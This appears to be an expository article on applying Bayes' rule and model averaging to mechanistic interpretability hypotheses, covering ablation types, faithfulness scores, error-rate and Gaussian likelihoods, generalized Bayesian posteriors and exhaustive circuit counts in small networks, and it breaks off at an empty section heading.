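# Bayesian posteriors and model averaging over mechanistic hypotheses for a neural network

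## Circuits, ablations and Bayes' rule

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how the internal parts of a trained neural network produce its outputs. Researchers propose a mechanistic hypothesis, which is a claim about which parts produce a behaviour or what algorithm those parts carry out, and test it by altering values inside the network and observing the output. Several hypotheses often survive these tests, but researchers usually report only one. A Bayesian would instead assign each hypothesis a probability, update the probabilities as results come in, and average the predictions of all the hypotheses, weighted by their current probabilities. Statisticians call this last step Bayesian model averaging. They have long used it for regressions and forecasts, but attempts to apply it to the inside of a neural network are recent and mostly partial.

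### Circuits and algorithms

Researchers can represent a neural network's computation as a graph whose nodes are parts of the computation and whose edges carry one part's output to another. They choose how finely to divide the computation. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, common nodes are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLPs, blocks of neurons that process each position separately. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that is hypothesised to produce a given behaviour.

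The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", and the model favours the recipient's name over the giver's in 99.3% of such cases. Wang and colleagues attribute this behaviour mainly to 26 of the 144 heads, which they describe as carrying out a three-step algorithm: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining one.

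Their account contains two hypotheses, one about parts and one about an algorithm, and either could be right while the other is wrong. A hypothesis about an algorithm can also be stated without one about parts. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers X, Y and Z, and wrote the candidate algorithms as small sets of equations. In one, an intermediate variable P holds X + Y and the output is P + Z. In another, P holds Y + Z and the output is X + P. Both always give the correct sum, so the network's answers to ordinary addition questions cannot distinguish them.

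### Ablations, swaps and faithfulness

An ablation replaces a component's activation (the value it computes on a given input) with something else, to see what changes. The simplest replacement is zero, but zero is arbitrary, since later parts of the network may rely on the component's usual output level as a constant. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results, and preferred mean ablation, which uses the component's average activation over a reference set of inputs. This removes information that varies across the set while keeping what is constant. Their reference sentences kept the original grammar but used three unrelated names, so an ablated head could still signal that a name was due, but not which one. Resample ablation uses the activation from a single other input instead of an average.

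To test a circuit, a researcher usually ablates everything outside it and checks how closely the remainder reproduces the full network's output. That closeness is the circuit's faithfulness. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, compute it as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is a score on the task, such as the margin of the correct answer over the alternative, N is the full network, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. If the margins were 3.5 for N, 0.5 for ∅ and 2.9 for C, f would be (2.9 − 0.5)/(3.5 − 0.5), or 0.8.

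A faithfulness of 0.8 does not mean that the circuit has an 80% chance of being correct. The score can even exceed 1, because Wang and colleagues found heads that make the right name less likely, and a circuit that omits such heads can outperform the whole network. The score also depends on the ablation method. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method. Some studies ablated whole nodes, which disturbs everything downstream, while others ablated single edges, which disturbs only one receiving component. Such seemingly minor changes substantially shifted the scores of published circuits, so a score is evidence about a circuit only when combined with the exact ablation that produced it.

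Ablation can also alter the mechanism under study. GPT-2 small contains what Wang and colleagues call backup heads, which start copying the name to the output only after an ablation removes the heads that normally do so. A head may therefore have been contributing to the output even if the output survives its ablation.

Hypotheses about algorithms need a more specific test, the interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on a second input, records the internal value that supposedly represents P, and inserts it into the run on the first input. The hypothesis then implies a particular new output. Suppose the first input is 2 + 3 + 4 and the second is 5 + 1 + 8. If the chosen place in the network holds X + Y, the inserted value is 6 and the output should be 10. If it holds Y + Z, the inserted value is 9 and the output should be 11. The share of such swaps on which the network and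 the algorithm agree is the interchange intervention accuracy, which Pîslar and colleagues use as their measure of faithfulness. The swap is the same operation on the network as a resample ablation, but the hypothesis adds a specific output to check. The formal theory in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) also covers swaps of a value spread over many components.

### Bayes' rule for a list of hypotheses

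Write D for the intervention results and h for a hypothesis. The prior p(h) is the probability of h before anyone uses the results, the likelihood p(D | h) is the probability that h assigns to the results actually observed, and the posterior p(h | D) is the probability of h afterwards. If exactly one hypothesis on the list is true, Bayes' rule gives

p(h | D) = p(D | h) p(h) / Σ p(D | h′) p(h′)

where the sum runs over every hypothesis h′ on the list. For comparing two hypotheses, Clyde and George (2004), in *Model Uncertainty*, a review of Bayesian methods for choosing among statistical models, put the rule in terms of odds:

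p(h₁ | D) / p(h₂ | D) = [p(D | h₁) / p(D | h₂)] × [p(h₁) / p(h₂)]

The first bracket is the Bayes factor, the ratio of the probabilities that the two hypotheses give to the same data.

In the addition example, suppose the network outputs 10 after the swap. Nobody expects a trained network to follow an algorithm without errors, so let the X + Y hypothesis give this result a probability of 0.8 and the Y + Z hypothesis a probability of 0.1 (both figures are invented). The Bayes factor is then 8 in favor of X + Y. With even prior odds, the posterior probability of X + Y is 8/9, or about 0.89. With prior odds of 1 to 4 for X + Y, it is 2/3. The equations for X + Y contain no error rate, so the 0.8 is an extra assumption that needs defending, as the prior does. A Bayes factor also requires both hypotheses to assign probabilities to the results of the same interventions, but Pîslar and colleagues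 search for the best location of P separately for each hypothesis, so their accuracies come from different interventions.

Model averaging then predicts something not yet observed, y, with the whole list:

p(y | D) = Σ p(y | h, D) p(h | D)

With the same invented figures and even prior, the averaged probability of y, the event that the next swap again comes out as X + Y implies, is 0.89 × 0.8 + 0.11 × 0.1, or about 0.72. A researcher who adopted only the more probable hypothesis would say 0.80. The gap is a small example of a problem that Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999) describe in *Bayesian model averaging*. In standard statistical practice, researchers select one model and then proceed as if it had generated the data, which leads to over-confident conclusions.

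Whether model averaging is useful depends on the question. *A Conceptual Introduction to Bayesian Model Averaging* (Hinne, Gronau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a passenger on a platform who needs to know how late the train will be, but doesn't care whether hail or a freight train is the cause. Hinne and colleagues consider averaging less useful when the models themselves are the object of study, as with rival physical theories. In interpretability, averaging over mechanistic hypotheses is useful for predicting what a network will do once a head is removed. It is of little use for finding out which algorithm the network runs, which requires the posterior over those hypotheses.

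Sometimes the available data cannot distinguish between hypotheses, a problem called non-identifiability. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a toy network with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components. Component v₁ computes x₂; v₂ and v₃ each compute x₁; v₄ and v₅ each compute x₁ XOR x₂; and v₆ always computes 0. (XOR returns 1 when an odd number of the values it combines are 1.) The network combines all six by XOR, the duplicates cancel, and the output is x₂. The circuit {v₁} alone also outputs x₂ on every input, and so does {v₂, v₄}. If the data are only these two circuits' outputs, compared with the full network's, the Bayes factor between the circuits is 1 and their posterior odds equal their prior odds. Exhaustive searches of small trained networks also find many incompatible explanations.

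In the toy network, "{v₁} is sufficient" and "{v₂, v₄} is sufficient" are both true, so a list of hypotheses whose probabilities sum to 1 cannot include both. Bayes' rule in the form above needs mutually exclusive claims, such as claims about which circuit is the smallest. A uniform prior can also be less neutral than it looks. Clyde and George point out that giving every subset of variables equal probability means expecting half the variables to be in the model. For the heads of GPT-2 small, this prior gives an expected circuit size of 72 heads, with a standard deviation of 6, so a 26-head circuit is more than seven standard deviations away.

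### Why a deterministic network needs probabilities

Researchers can be uncertain about a network's mechanism even when they know every weight. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) points out that the activations and output are deterministic for a fixed input and a fixed intervention, and that randomness enters only when someone samples the inputs and interventions. An ideal reasoner who knew the weights and could trace all their consequences would give every precise mechanistic hypothesis a probability of 0 or 1. Researchers fall short of that ideal in two respects.

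Ablation experiments try only some of the possible inputs and interventions. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that swapping the examples of a concept for equivalent ones can yield a substantially different circuit. To address this, Asiaee defines fidelity as an average over a stated distribution of inputs and interventions, then puts an interval around the estimate. By the simplest formula in Asiaee's paper, 738 randomly drawn tests are enough to estimate the average to within ±0.05 at 95% confidence. The interval measures how well one hypothesis does on that population of tests. It is not a posterior over hypotheses, because it doesn't compare that hypothesis with rivals that might do equally well.

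The other shortfall is computational. GPT-2 small's 144 heads have 2¹⁴⁴ subsets, about 2 × 10⁴³, even before counting edges. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that many versions of the problem of finding a sufficient circuit are NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with network size. The difficulty remains even for shallow networks, and many of the problems are also hard to approximate. These are worst-case results for multi-layer perceptrons, which are simpler than transformers, so they do not show that any particular trained network is hard to analyse.

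Formal verification, which uses software to prove that a property holds at every point in a region, can answer narrower questions exactly. Hadad and colleagues use it to certify that a circuit stays close to its network throughout a continuous neighbourhood of inputs. In their experiments on vision models, circuits found by sampling lost their faithfulness under minute changes to the input. However, each proof takes a lot of computation, and two different circuits can both pass. Researchers can use probabilities over mechanisms to reason about the remaining uncertainty. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* because a researcher sees only finitely many queries and runs. They argue that when these do not determine the explanation, a posterior that stays spread out reports the uncertainty honestly.

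### Four meanings of a distribution over mechanisms

Researchers who assign numbers between 0 and 1 to circuits or algorithms mean different things by them, even in the work closest to the Bayesian programme. Hadad and colleagues' six-component network is small enough to illustrate how much these meanings can differ.

The number may be a researcher's degree of belief that a hypothesis is true. This is the kind of probability that Bayes' rule gives and that Méloux and colleagues mean. If a researcher's beliefs are well calibrated, about 80% of the claims they rate at 80% should turn out true. The toy network can be worked out by hand in a few minutes, which leaves no doubt, so the probability that v₁ suffices by itself is 1.

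It may instead be the share of analysis settings that return a result. *CIRCUS* (2026) prunes one set of measurements under many different settings and scores each edge by how often it survives. The paper likens these scores to posterior inclusion probabilities. An edge's inclusion probability is the total posterior probability of all hypotheses that contain it. But a survival rate depends on which settings the analyst chose, and all of them may share the same fault. Suppose a search of the toy network starts with all six components and drops them one at a time whenever the output stays correct. In any order, it removes only v₆, because removing any one of the other five breaks the output. v₂ therefore survives in 100% of orders, although the network still gives the correct output when v₂ and v₃ are both removed.

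A distribution can also describe the set of ablations under which the network still works. By hand count, 16 of the 64 ways of keeping or removing the toy network's components leave the output correct on every input. Each component is present in exactly half of those 16, even v₆, which contributes nothing. This 50% is a fact about the network and the chosen kind of ablation, not a measure of anyone's uncertainty, so it would stay the same even if the researcher knew everything about the network.

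Finally, the network may run a mixture of algorithms. Pîslar and colleagues model GPT-2 small as using different computational states for different inputs, so one set of equations describes it on some sums and another set on others. A weight of 0.7 would then mean that an algorithm is used on 70% of the inputs, and a researcher could be certain of that figure. The averaging formula is the same whether its weights are beliefs or shares of inputs, but the weights change differently as evidence accumulates. If the network always uses one algorithm and the tests can distinguish it from its rivals, the posterior probability of that algorithm approaches 1. If the network switches between two, more data only make the estimate of the split more precise, and a Bayesian who considers just the two pure algorithms may end up nearly certain of one of them and wrong about a large share of the inputs.

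## The proposal to infer explanations as parameters, and the likelihood it needs

To apply Bayes' rule to a network's mechanism, a researcher needs a list of hypotheses, a prior and a likelihood. Méloux and colleagues offer a general way to set these up. They suggest treating an explanation of a network as an unknown statistical parameter, like the average height of a population, that researchers estimate from data and report with its uncertainty. The data are computational traces, which are records of the activations and outputs that the network produces on sampled inputs, with or without interventions.

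### Explanations as parameters

In this scheme, a researcher defines an interpretability task by choosing a query distribution, a surrogate class and a discrepancy measure. The query distribution μ fixes which questions about the network the explanation should answer, and how much weight each carries. A typical query asks what the output would be if a certain head's activation took a certain value. The surrogate class E contains the admissible explanations, for example all subsets of a model's heads. Méloux and colleagues call them surrogates because each is a simpler model that stands in for the network. The discrepancy measure D gives the distance between the network's answer to a query and the surrogate's answer. The risk of an explanation e is its average discrepancy:

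L(e) = E_{q∼μ} [ D(q(N), S_e(q)) ]

Here q(N) is network N's answer to query q, and S_e(q) is the answer that explanation e implies. The best explanation is the one with the lowest risk. The task is identifiable if only one explanation has that risk, apart from variants that the researcher treats as equivalent.

Méloux and colleagues think that most common tasks fail this condition, often because parallel pathways can each produce the same behaviour. The effect of ablating a single component is identifiable because the researcher has specified both the network and the intervention, but the claim that the mechanism is in that component is not.

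The scheme also defines what a posterior would describe. Méloux and colleagues deny that a network has one correct explanation regardless of purpose, but once someone has chosen μ, E and D, the lowest-risk explanation is a fact about the network. A posterior of 0.8 for a circuit would mean an 80% probability that it is the best surrogate in E for those queries. That is a weaker claim than "the network works this way", and it could hold for a poor circuit if everything else in E were worse.

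For the Bayesian version, they suggest a prior π(e) over explanations and a likelihood P(T | e) for the traces T, with the posterior proportional to their product. The prior could favour sparse or modular explanations or draw on related studies. A researcher could then report a credible set of explanations that together hold, say, 95% of the posterior probability. The posterior narrows as results that distinguish between explanations come in, and the researcher can choose the next query to reduce the remaining uncertainty as much as possible.

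Méloux and colleagues make this proposal in a paragraph of suggestions for future work and don't compute such a posterior. They say that the likelihood describes how an explanation generates traces, but they give no formula for it. This omission matters because an explanation doesn't itself give the probabilities of the traces, just as the equations in the addition example contained no error rate. The likelihood has to specify how often, and by how much, even the best surrogate would get a query wrong.

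### Exact agreement and error rates

The strictest likelihood gives probability 1 to the result that a hypothesis predicts and 0 to everything else. One failed prediction then permanently eliminates the hypothesis, whatever its prior. This would be reasonable for a complete description of a deterministic network, but mechanistic hypotheses are simplifications, and even good ones make some wrong predictions. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models in which most weights are zero to make their circuits easier to read, and reports that even these circuits are far from fully faithful. If every hypothesis on the list has failed at least once, the denominator in Bayes' rule is zero and the posterior is undefined.

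A more forgiving choice is to fix an error rate ε. Each hypothesis gives probability 1 − ε to the result it predicts and ε to the opposite result. If k out of n independent tests come out as predicted, then

p(D | h) = (1 − ε)^k ε^(n−k)

A test changes the odds between two hypotheses only when they predict different results. It then multiplies the odds by (1 − ε)/ε in favour of the one that predicted correctly, where ε is the error rate. This factor is 99 for an error rate of 1%, 9 for 10% and about 2.3 for 30%, so the choice of ε largely determines how fast the researcher becomes confident.

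### Two heads and three ablations

Suppose a researcher has three hypotheses about how a network performs some task: head A does it, head B does it, or either head suffices without the other. The hypotheses have equal priors, and the error rate is 10%.

The researcher ablates A, and the behaviour survives. This result had a probability of 0.1 under the hypothesis that A does the task, and 0.9 under each of the other two. Dividing by the total of 1.9 gives posteriors of about 0.05, 0.47 and 0.47. The researcher then ablates B, and the behaviour survives again. This result had a probability of only 0.1 under the hypothesis that B does the task. Ablating both heads stops the behaviour, as all three hypotheses predicted.

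| Result so far | A does it | B does it | Either suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Survives ablating A | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Also survives ablating B | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| Stops when both are ablated | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.82 |

The probability of "A does it" rises from 0.05 to 0.09 in the second test because that hypothesis predicted the result correctly and "B does it" lost most of its probability.

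Model averaging shows in advance which tests are worth running. After the first ablation, the averaged probability that the behaviour will survive ablating B is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.47 × 0.1 + 0.47 × 0.9, or about 0.52. The result will be informative because the outcome is uncertain and the leading hypotheses make different predictions about it. For the double ablation, the probability of survival is 0.1 under every hypothesis, so neither outcome can change the posterior.

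The double ablation is a waste of time only with this list of three hypotheses. If we add a fourth, that neither head matters, and give all four equal priors, "either suffices" and "neither matters" are tied at 0.45 after the two single ablations, since both predicted survival each time. When the double ablation stops the behaviour, "either suffices" rises to 0.75 and "neither matters" falls to 0.08. With the original list, the three posteriors would still have been 0.09, 0.09 and 0.82 if the behaviour had survived the double ablation, even though every hypothesis had predicted that it would stop. To notice that a hypothesis is missing, the researcher has to look at the probability of the data under all the hypotheses (here 0.1) as well as at the posterior.

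The error rate need not be a fixed number either. A researcher who has no idea what it is can spread the prior for ε evenly between 0 and 1. Averaging the likelihood over ε then gives k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!. After the two single ablations, the posterior of "either suffices" is only 0.50 instead of 0.82. The double ablation now raises it to 0.60, because a third success out of three is also evidence that the hypothesis has a low error rate. An even prior is too pessimistic, since it puts half its weight on error rates above one half, but it shows how much of the 0.82 came from assuming a 10% error rate.

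Something like "either suffices" occurs in GPT-2 small. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, remove the three main heads that write the recipient's name to the output. The margin of the right name over the wrong one, initially 2.57, changes by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

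These backups also suggest a hypothesis missing from the two-head list, that A does the task and B is idle until A is removed. It makes the same three predictions as "either suffices", so the Bayes factor between them is 1, and a researcher could separate the two only by examining what B contributes while A is working. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single components in the intact network can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from a head that does nothing. Their method measures how much the effect of ablating each head grows once the main heads are removed. It ranks a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with about 67% for the best method that uses only the intact network.

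Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, turn this into a calculation researchers can do before seeing any results. Two hypotheses are indistinguishable if they make the same prediction for every internal state that the interventions produce. Kadu and colleagues consider components with linear relationships between them, and hypotheses that are polynomials of degree three or less. Swapping in activations at one component at a time leaves 30.0% of the dimensions of this hypothesis class untested when there are two components and 71.4% when there are five. No number of prompts would help, because each prompt gives a Bayes factor of 1 between indistinguishable hypotheses.

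Real networks are less extreme. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, single swaps always provided some evidence about every hypothesis of this type, but often only weak evidence. In 171 of the runs, the interaction predicted by the connection between two components was over ten times as visible, in mean square, when Kadu and colleagues changed both components at once. Such interactions can still be small. For one connection in the name-completion circuit, changing the upstream head altered the downstream head's effect by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size.

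### Predicting the size of an effect

Words like "survives" and "stops" put a threshold on what is really a continuous measurement. A Gaussian likelihood uses the measurement itself. If hypothesis h predicts a change of m_h in the margin and the researcher observes y, then

p(y | h) ∝ exp( −(y − m_h)² / 2σ² )

where σ is the typical size of the prediction error. With the same σ for both hypotheses, the logarithm of the Bayes factor is the difference between their squared errors, divided by 2σ².

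The measured change of 0.28 in GPT-2 small can be compared with two simplified predictions, invented for illustration. If the three main heads are solely responsible for the behaviour, removing them should change the margin by the full 2.57. If the backups compensate perfectly, the change should be 0. For the same observation, the Bayes factor in favour of the backups is about 31,000 with σ = 0.5, about 13 with σ = 1, and less than 2 with σ = 2.

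Repeating the measurement can't provide an estimate of σ, because a deterministic network returns the same number every time. Variation across prompts is more useful, although it misses errors that all the prompts share. σ should measure how far the predictions of a correct but simplified hypothesis tend to fall from the measured values, and estimating that requires a record of past predictions by hypotheses known to be correct. Each hypothesis must also predict a number, which "head A does the task" doesn't. A Gaussian likelihood is also sensitive to outliers. Miller and colleagues found single prompts on which the name-completion circuit recovered more than 10,000% of the full model's margin. One such prompt can outweigh all the others, so a distribution with heavier tails would be safer.

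### A loss in place of a likelihood

Researchers already have scores for how badly a circuit does, and some statisticians would let them use such a score directly. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, replace the likelihood with a loss:

p(h | D) ∝ p(h) exp( −η L(h, D) )

L is the total loss of hypothesis h on the data, and η sets how much the data count relative to the prior. Statisticians call the result a generalised or Gibbs posterior. The main argument for it is coherence, which means that updating on one batch of data and then another should give the same result as updating on both together. Exponentials of summed losses have this property. Bissiri and colleagues show that the formula also gives the distribution that minimises the sum of expected loss and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the prior. KL divergence is a standard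 measure of how far one distribution is from another.

The approach suits the scheme of Méloux and colleagues well. Bissiri and colleagues want beliefs about whatever minimises the expected loss, and the best surrogate is by definition the explanation with the lowest expected discrepancy. With D as the loss, a researcher who has specified a task needs only a prior and a value of η. *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) already uses the formula elsewhere in explainable AI, for distributions over altered inputs rather than over mechanisms.

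The difficulty is choosing η. At zero the data have no effect, and as η grows the posterior concentrates on the hypothesis with the lowest loss, however small its lead. Bissiri and colleagues describe several ways to choose a value. The easiest to apply here is to imagine a result and decide what Bayes factor it should give. If the loss counts failed predictions, and one failure should shift the odds by 9 to 1, then η is the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2, which reproduces the two-head example exactly. Another of their rules chooses η so that, before any data, the expected loss from the data equals the expected penalty from the prior. With equal priors this gives η = 0, and they advise against the rule in that case. One can also put a prior on η, or tune it until the posterior's intervals contain the true value as often as ordinary confidence intervals do. For circuits, the equivalent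 would be to tune η on networks with known mechanisms until the posterior is well calibrated.

Bissiri and colleagues say the result counts as a belief. McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, argue that it does only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, up to a scale factor and a term that depends only on the data. Otherwise, they regard the weights as a rule for spreading one's choice over the options, and the "prior" as a default setting for that rule.

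They also provide a test, which sums exp(−η × loss) over all possible results for each hypothesis. If the total differs between hypotheses, no likelihood with that η yields the same posterior. The two-head example passes because each hypothesis has a loss of 0 for one result and 1 for the other, so every total is 1 + exp(−η). It would fail if it included the hypothesis that something else is going on, with no prediction about any ablation. That hypothesis always has a loss of 0, so its total is 2. In the Gibbs posterior it would tie with "either suffices" despite predicting nothing. A proper likelihood has to divide a total probability of 1 between the two results, say 0.5 each. After two ablations the vague hypothesis would then have a likelihood of 0.25, compared with 0.81 for "either suffices".

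A common loss for circuits is the KL divergence between the full network's distribution over next tokens (the words or word pieces it outputs) and the circuit's. This loss is linked to likelihood because, apart from a term that is the same for every circuit, it equals the average negative log-probability that the circuit gives to a token sampled from the full network. Setting η to 1 therefore counts each prompt as one sampled token. The researcher could instead sample a thousand tokens from the same prompt, or use the whole distribution, and nothing in the network determines which choice is right. Suppose two circuits have average divergences of 0.21 and 0.26 over 100 prompts (invented figures). With η = 1, adding the losses over the prompts gives odds of about 148 to 1 in favor of the first circuit, while averaging them gives 1.05 to 1.

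McAlinn and Takanashi also warn against using these posteriors to compare whole classes of explanation, such as circuits and algorithms. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, the Bayes factor between two classes is the ratio of their normalising constants. With a general loss, adding a term that depends only on the data leaves each posterior unchanged but can change that ratio by any amount. They recommend comparing the classes by how well they predict held-out data, and reporting the loss, its units, η and how the researcher chose it. Such weights are adequate for a researcher who only wants good predictions of the next ablation, but a claim like "I am 82% sure that either head suffices" needs a loss that passes McAlinn and Takanashi's test, or evidence that such weights have matched the truth before.

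### Ten prompts under one ablation

The error-rate formula multiplies probabilities as if the tests were independent. Suppose the researcher in the two-head example had ablated A on ten prompts instead of one, and the behaviour had survived on all ten. Each result alone favours "B does it" over "A does it" by 9 to 1. Counting the prompts as ten independent experiments gives 9¹⁰ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1.

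No single ablation can justify that much confidence. The 10% error rate stood for anything that could make a correct hypothesis fail, such as a backup head or a replacement value that still carries the relevant information. These faults tend to affect every prompt at once. If they always do, the probability of ten survivals is 0.1 if A does the task and 0.9 if B does, so the Bayes factor is still 9, as it would be with ten thousand prompts.

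Most real cases lie in between. Survey statisticians handle clustered answers by dividing the sample size n by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation within a cluster. With ten prompts, a correlation of 0.5 leaves about 1.8 effective tests and a Bayes factor of roughly 54, while a correlation of 0.1 leaves about 5.3 tests and a factor of roughly 105,000. This shortcut is crude, and a better likelihood would have one error term for the ablation and another for each prompt.

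The same mistake occurs elsewhere in research on language models. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) lists it among the threats to psychological studies of these models and gives the example of an analyst treating 1,000 completions as 1,000 independent participants. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), an interpretability paper, avoids it by grouping each prompt with its paraphrases and all the text generated from them. For one of its measurements, treating the rows as independent would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

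Ten prompts from one template probably share their faults, so using ten different templates gives more independent evidence. But prompts from different templates may not share a mechanism, in which case they don't all test the same explanation. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, find that prompts with different templates tend to activate different circuits.

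More prompts also make a score more precise, but they may not distinguish the candidates. Asiaee tested five name-completion circuits with 3 to 13 heads, restoring each circuit's activations in a run on an altered prompt and measuring how much of the normal behaviour returned. The estimates for all five lay between 0.959 and 0.972. Even for the three-head circuit, 110 runs were enough to certify a recovery of at least 0.90 with 95% confidence.

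### The type of ablation

In 2024, Miller and colleagues retested published circuits and showed how much a faithfulness score depends on the ablation. Wang and colleagues had reported that their name-completion circuit recovers 87% of the full model's margin when mean ablation removes the heads outside it. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the edges outside the circuit, the figure was close to 150%. Another published circuit, for recalling which sport an athlete plays, worked under mean ablation but scored zero under resample ablation. Miller and colleagues concluded that the ablation is part of the definition of the task. Under zero ablation, for instance, a circuit also has to include the parts that make the model output a name at all.

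Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain part of the disagreement. Replacing an activation deletes information about the input, but it can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. A value from another sentence may indicate to later layers that the input was that other sentence, and a zero may produce a combination of signals that never occurred in training. To reduce spoofing, they use optimal ablation, which replaces the activation with the constant that harms the output least. For the median component on the name-completion task, optimal ablation did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. By this measure, most of the damage from the usual ablations comes from the replacement value.

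Work from 2026 finds that the problem persists. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, scored the same circuits under several ablations. They compared pairs of equally sized circuits on a task of completing a range of years. The faithfulness score favoured the circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour less well in 4.4% of pairs under resample ablation and 53.4% under zero ablation. In comparisons with the published name-completion circuit, however, mean ablation was worse than zero ablation, with such errors in 33.9% of pairs rather than 3.9%. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports scores for three circuits for completing code documentation, all found with resample ablation. Under mean ablation, two scored 0.00 and the third still scored 0.92.

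The choice of ablation can also change the answer to a scientific question. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models copy rare and common tokens by different mechanisms. They extracted a separate circuit for each frequency band and tested whether the edges unique to one band helped that band most. Under resample ablation, these edges did help their own band most, by a small but statistically significant 0.016 to 0.029 points of accuracy. Under mean ablation the advantage was not significant in any of the five models, and under zero ablation it was at most 0.012. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the effect to resampling, although they note that zero ablation pushed the larger models close to chance, leaving little room for a difference to appear. Someone who updated on the resampling results alone would have become more confident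 in specialised mechanisms that probably don't exist.

In Méloux and colleagues' scheme, the remedy is to make the ablation part of the query. The likelihood becomes p(y | h, a), the probability of result y given hypothesis h and ablation a. A hypothesis can then imply different results for different ablations. Suppose a component carries the identity of the sport, and the model chooses among three sports. Mean ablation of that component should reduce accuracy to chance, about 33%. Resample ablation should substitute another athlete's sport, reducing accuracy to nearly 0%. Miller and colleagues observed both figures when they ablated the sports circuit itself. Results that look contradictory as faithfulness scores can therefore support the same hypothesis.

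Some ablations cannot test a particular hypothesis. In one task in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the two prompts of each pair contain the same variable name. Swapping activations between them leaves the name intact, so a circuit scores equally well with or without the part that copies the name. Mean ablation reveals when that part is missing.

Spoofing and self-repair also cause opposite errors, which a single symmetric error rate cannot distinguish. Spoofing can stop the behaviour after ablating a head that was not responsible for it, while self-repair can preserve the behaviour after ablating a head that was. In the two-head example, zero ablation of A might stop the behaviour 40% of the time if B does the task and 90% of the time if A does it (again, invented figures). If the behaviour continues, the evidence favours B by 0.6/0.1, or 6 to 1. If it stops, the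 evidence favours A by only 0.9/0.4, or 2.25 to 1. In a network with strong backups and with a gentler ablation, continued behaviour would instead be the weaker evidence.

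## Small networks in which every candidate circuit can be counted

The two-head example had only three hypotheses, to keep the arithmetic short. The full list for GPT-2 small is too long to write out, but in a network with a few neurons a computer can try every circuit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) did this for networks trained on logic functions such as XOR. Nearly all the networks with any perfect explanation had several, and some had hundreds of thousands. The study lists the hypotheses and applies a pass-or-fail version of the likelihood, but it doesn't assign priors or compute a posterior.

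### The tests and the counts

The basic network has two inputs, two hidden layers of equal width and one output. Méloux and colleagues searched each trained network in two ways. In the circuit-first search, they ran subsets of the neurons and connections with everything else deleted, and kept those that made no errors on the validation data. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, by choosing a cut-off that splits its activations into 0s and 1s. In the algorithm-first search, they started from formulas for the function and looked for neurons that could hold each formula's intermediate values. A formula passed only if its interchange intervention accuracy was exactly 1.

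One XOR network with three neurons per hidden layer had 85 perfect circuits and 45,543 ways to interpret them as logic gates. Two hand-picked formulas fitted that network in 159 places. No network had exactly one explanation in the circuit-first search. As each hidden layer grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 in that search and from 8 to about 3,700 in the algorithm-first search.

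These figures exclude networks with no valid explanation, but they are otherwise too low. To save time, the main search skipped circuits that kept 70% or more of the network. It also limited each gate to one neuron, and more flexible ways of matching variables to activations would add candidates.

Training a network on several gates at once reduced the count, though only up to four gates. Random, untrained networks that happened to compute a gate also had several explanations, so the ambiguity doesn't depend on training. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

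A circuit with 24 gate readings shows how the numbers get so large. Its first hidden neuron's activation is high when both inputs are 0, middling when only one input is 1, and low when both are 1. With a cut-off of −0.003, the neuron computes NAND, which is 0 only when both inputs are 1, and with a cut-off of 0.321 it computes NOR, which is 1 only when both inputs are 0. The second neuron has the same three levels, so one reading makes the first neuron NAND and the second NOR, and another swaps them. Both readings give the right answer on all four inputs because XOR is "NAND and not NOR".

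An interchange intervention could separate these two readings, but the circuit-first search doesn't use one. A researcher could run the network on (0, 0) and replace the first neuron's activation with its activation from (0, 1). If that neuron computes NAND, its value is still 1 and the output should stay at 0. If it computes NOR, its value falls to 0 and the output should change to 1. Some of the 45,543 explanations are therefore tied only because the tests were too weak to separate them.

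### A uniform prior over the survivors

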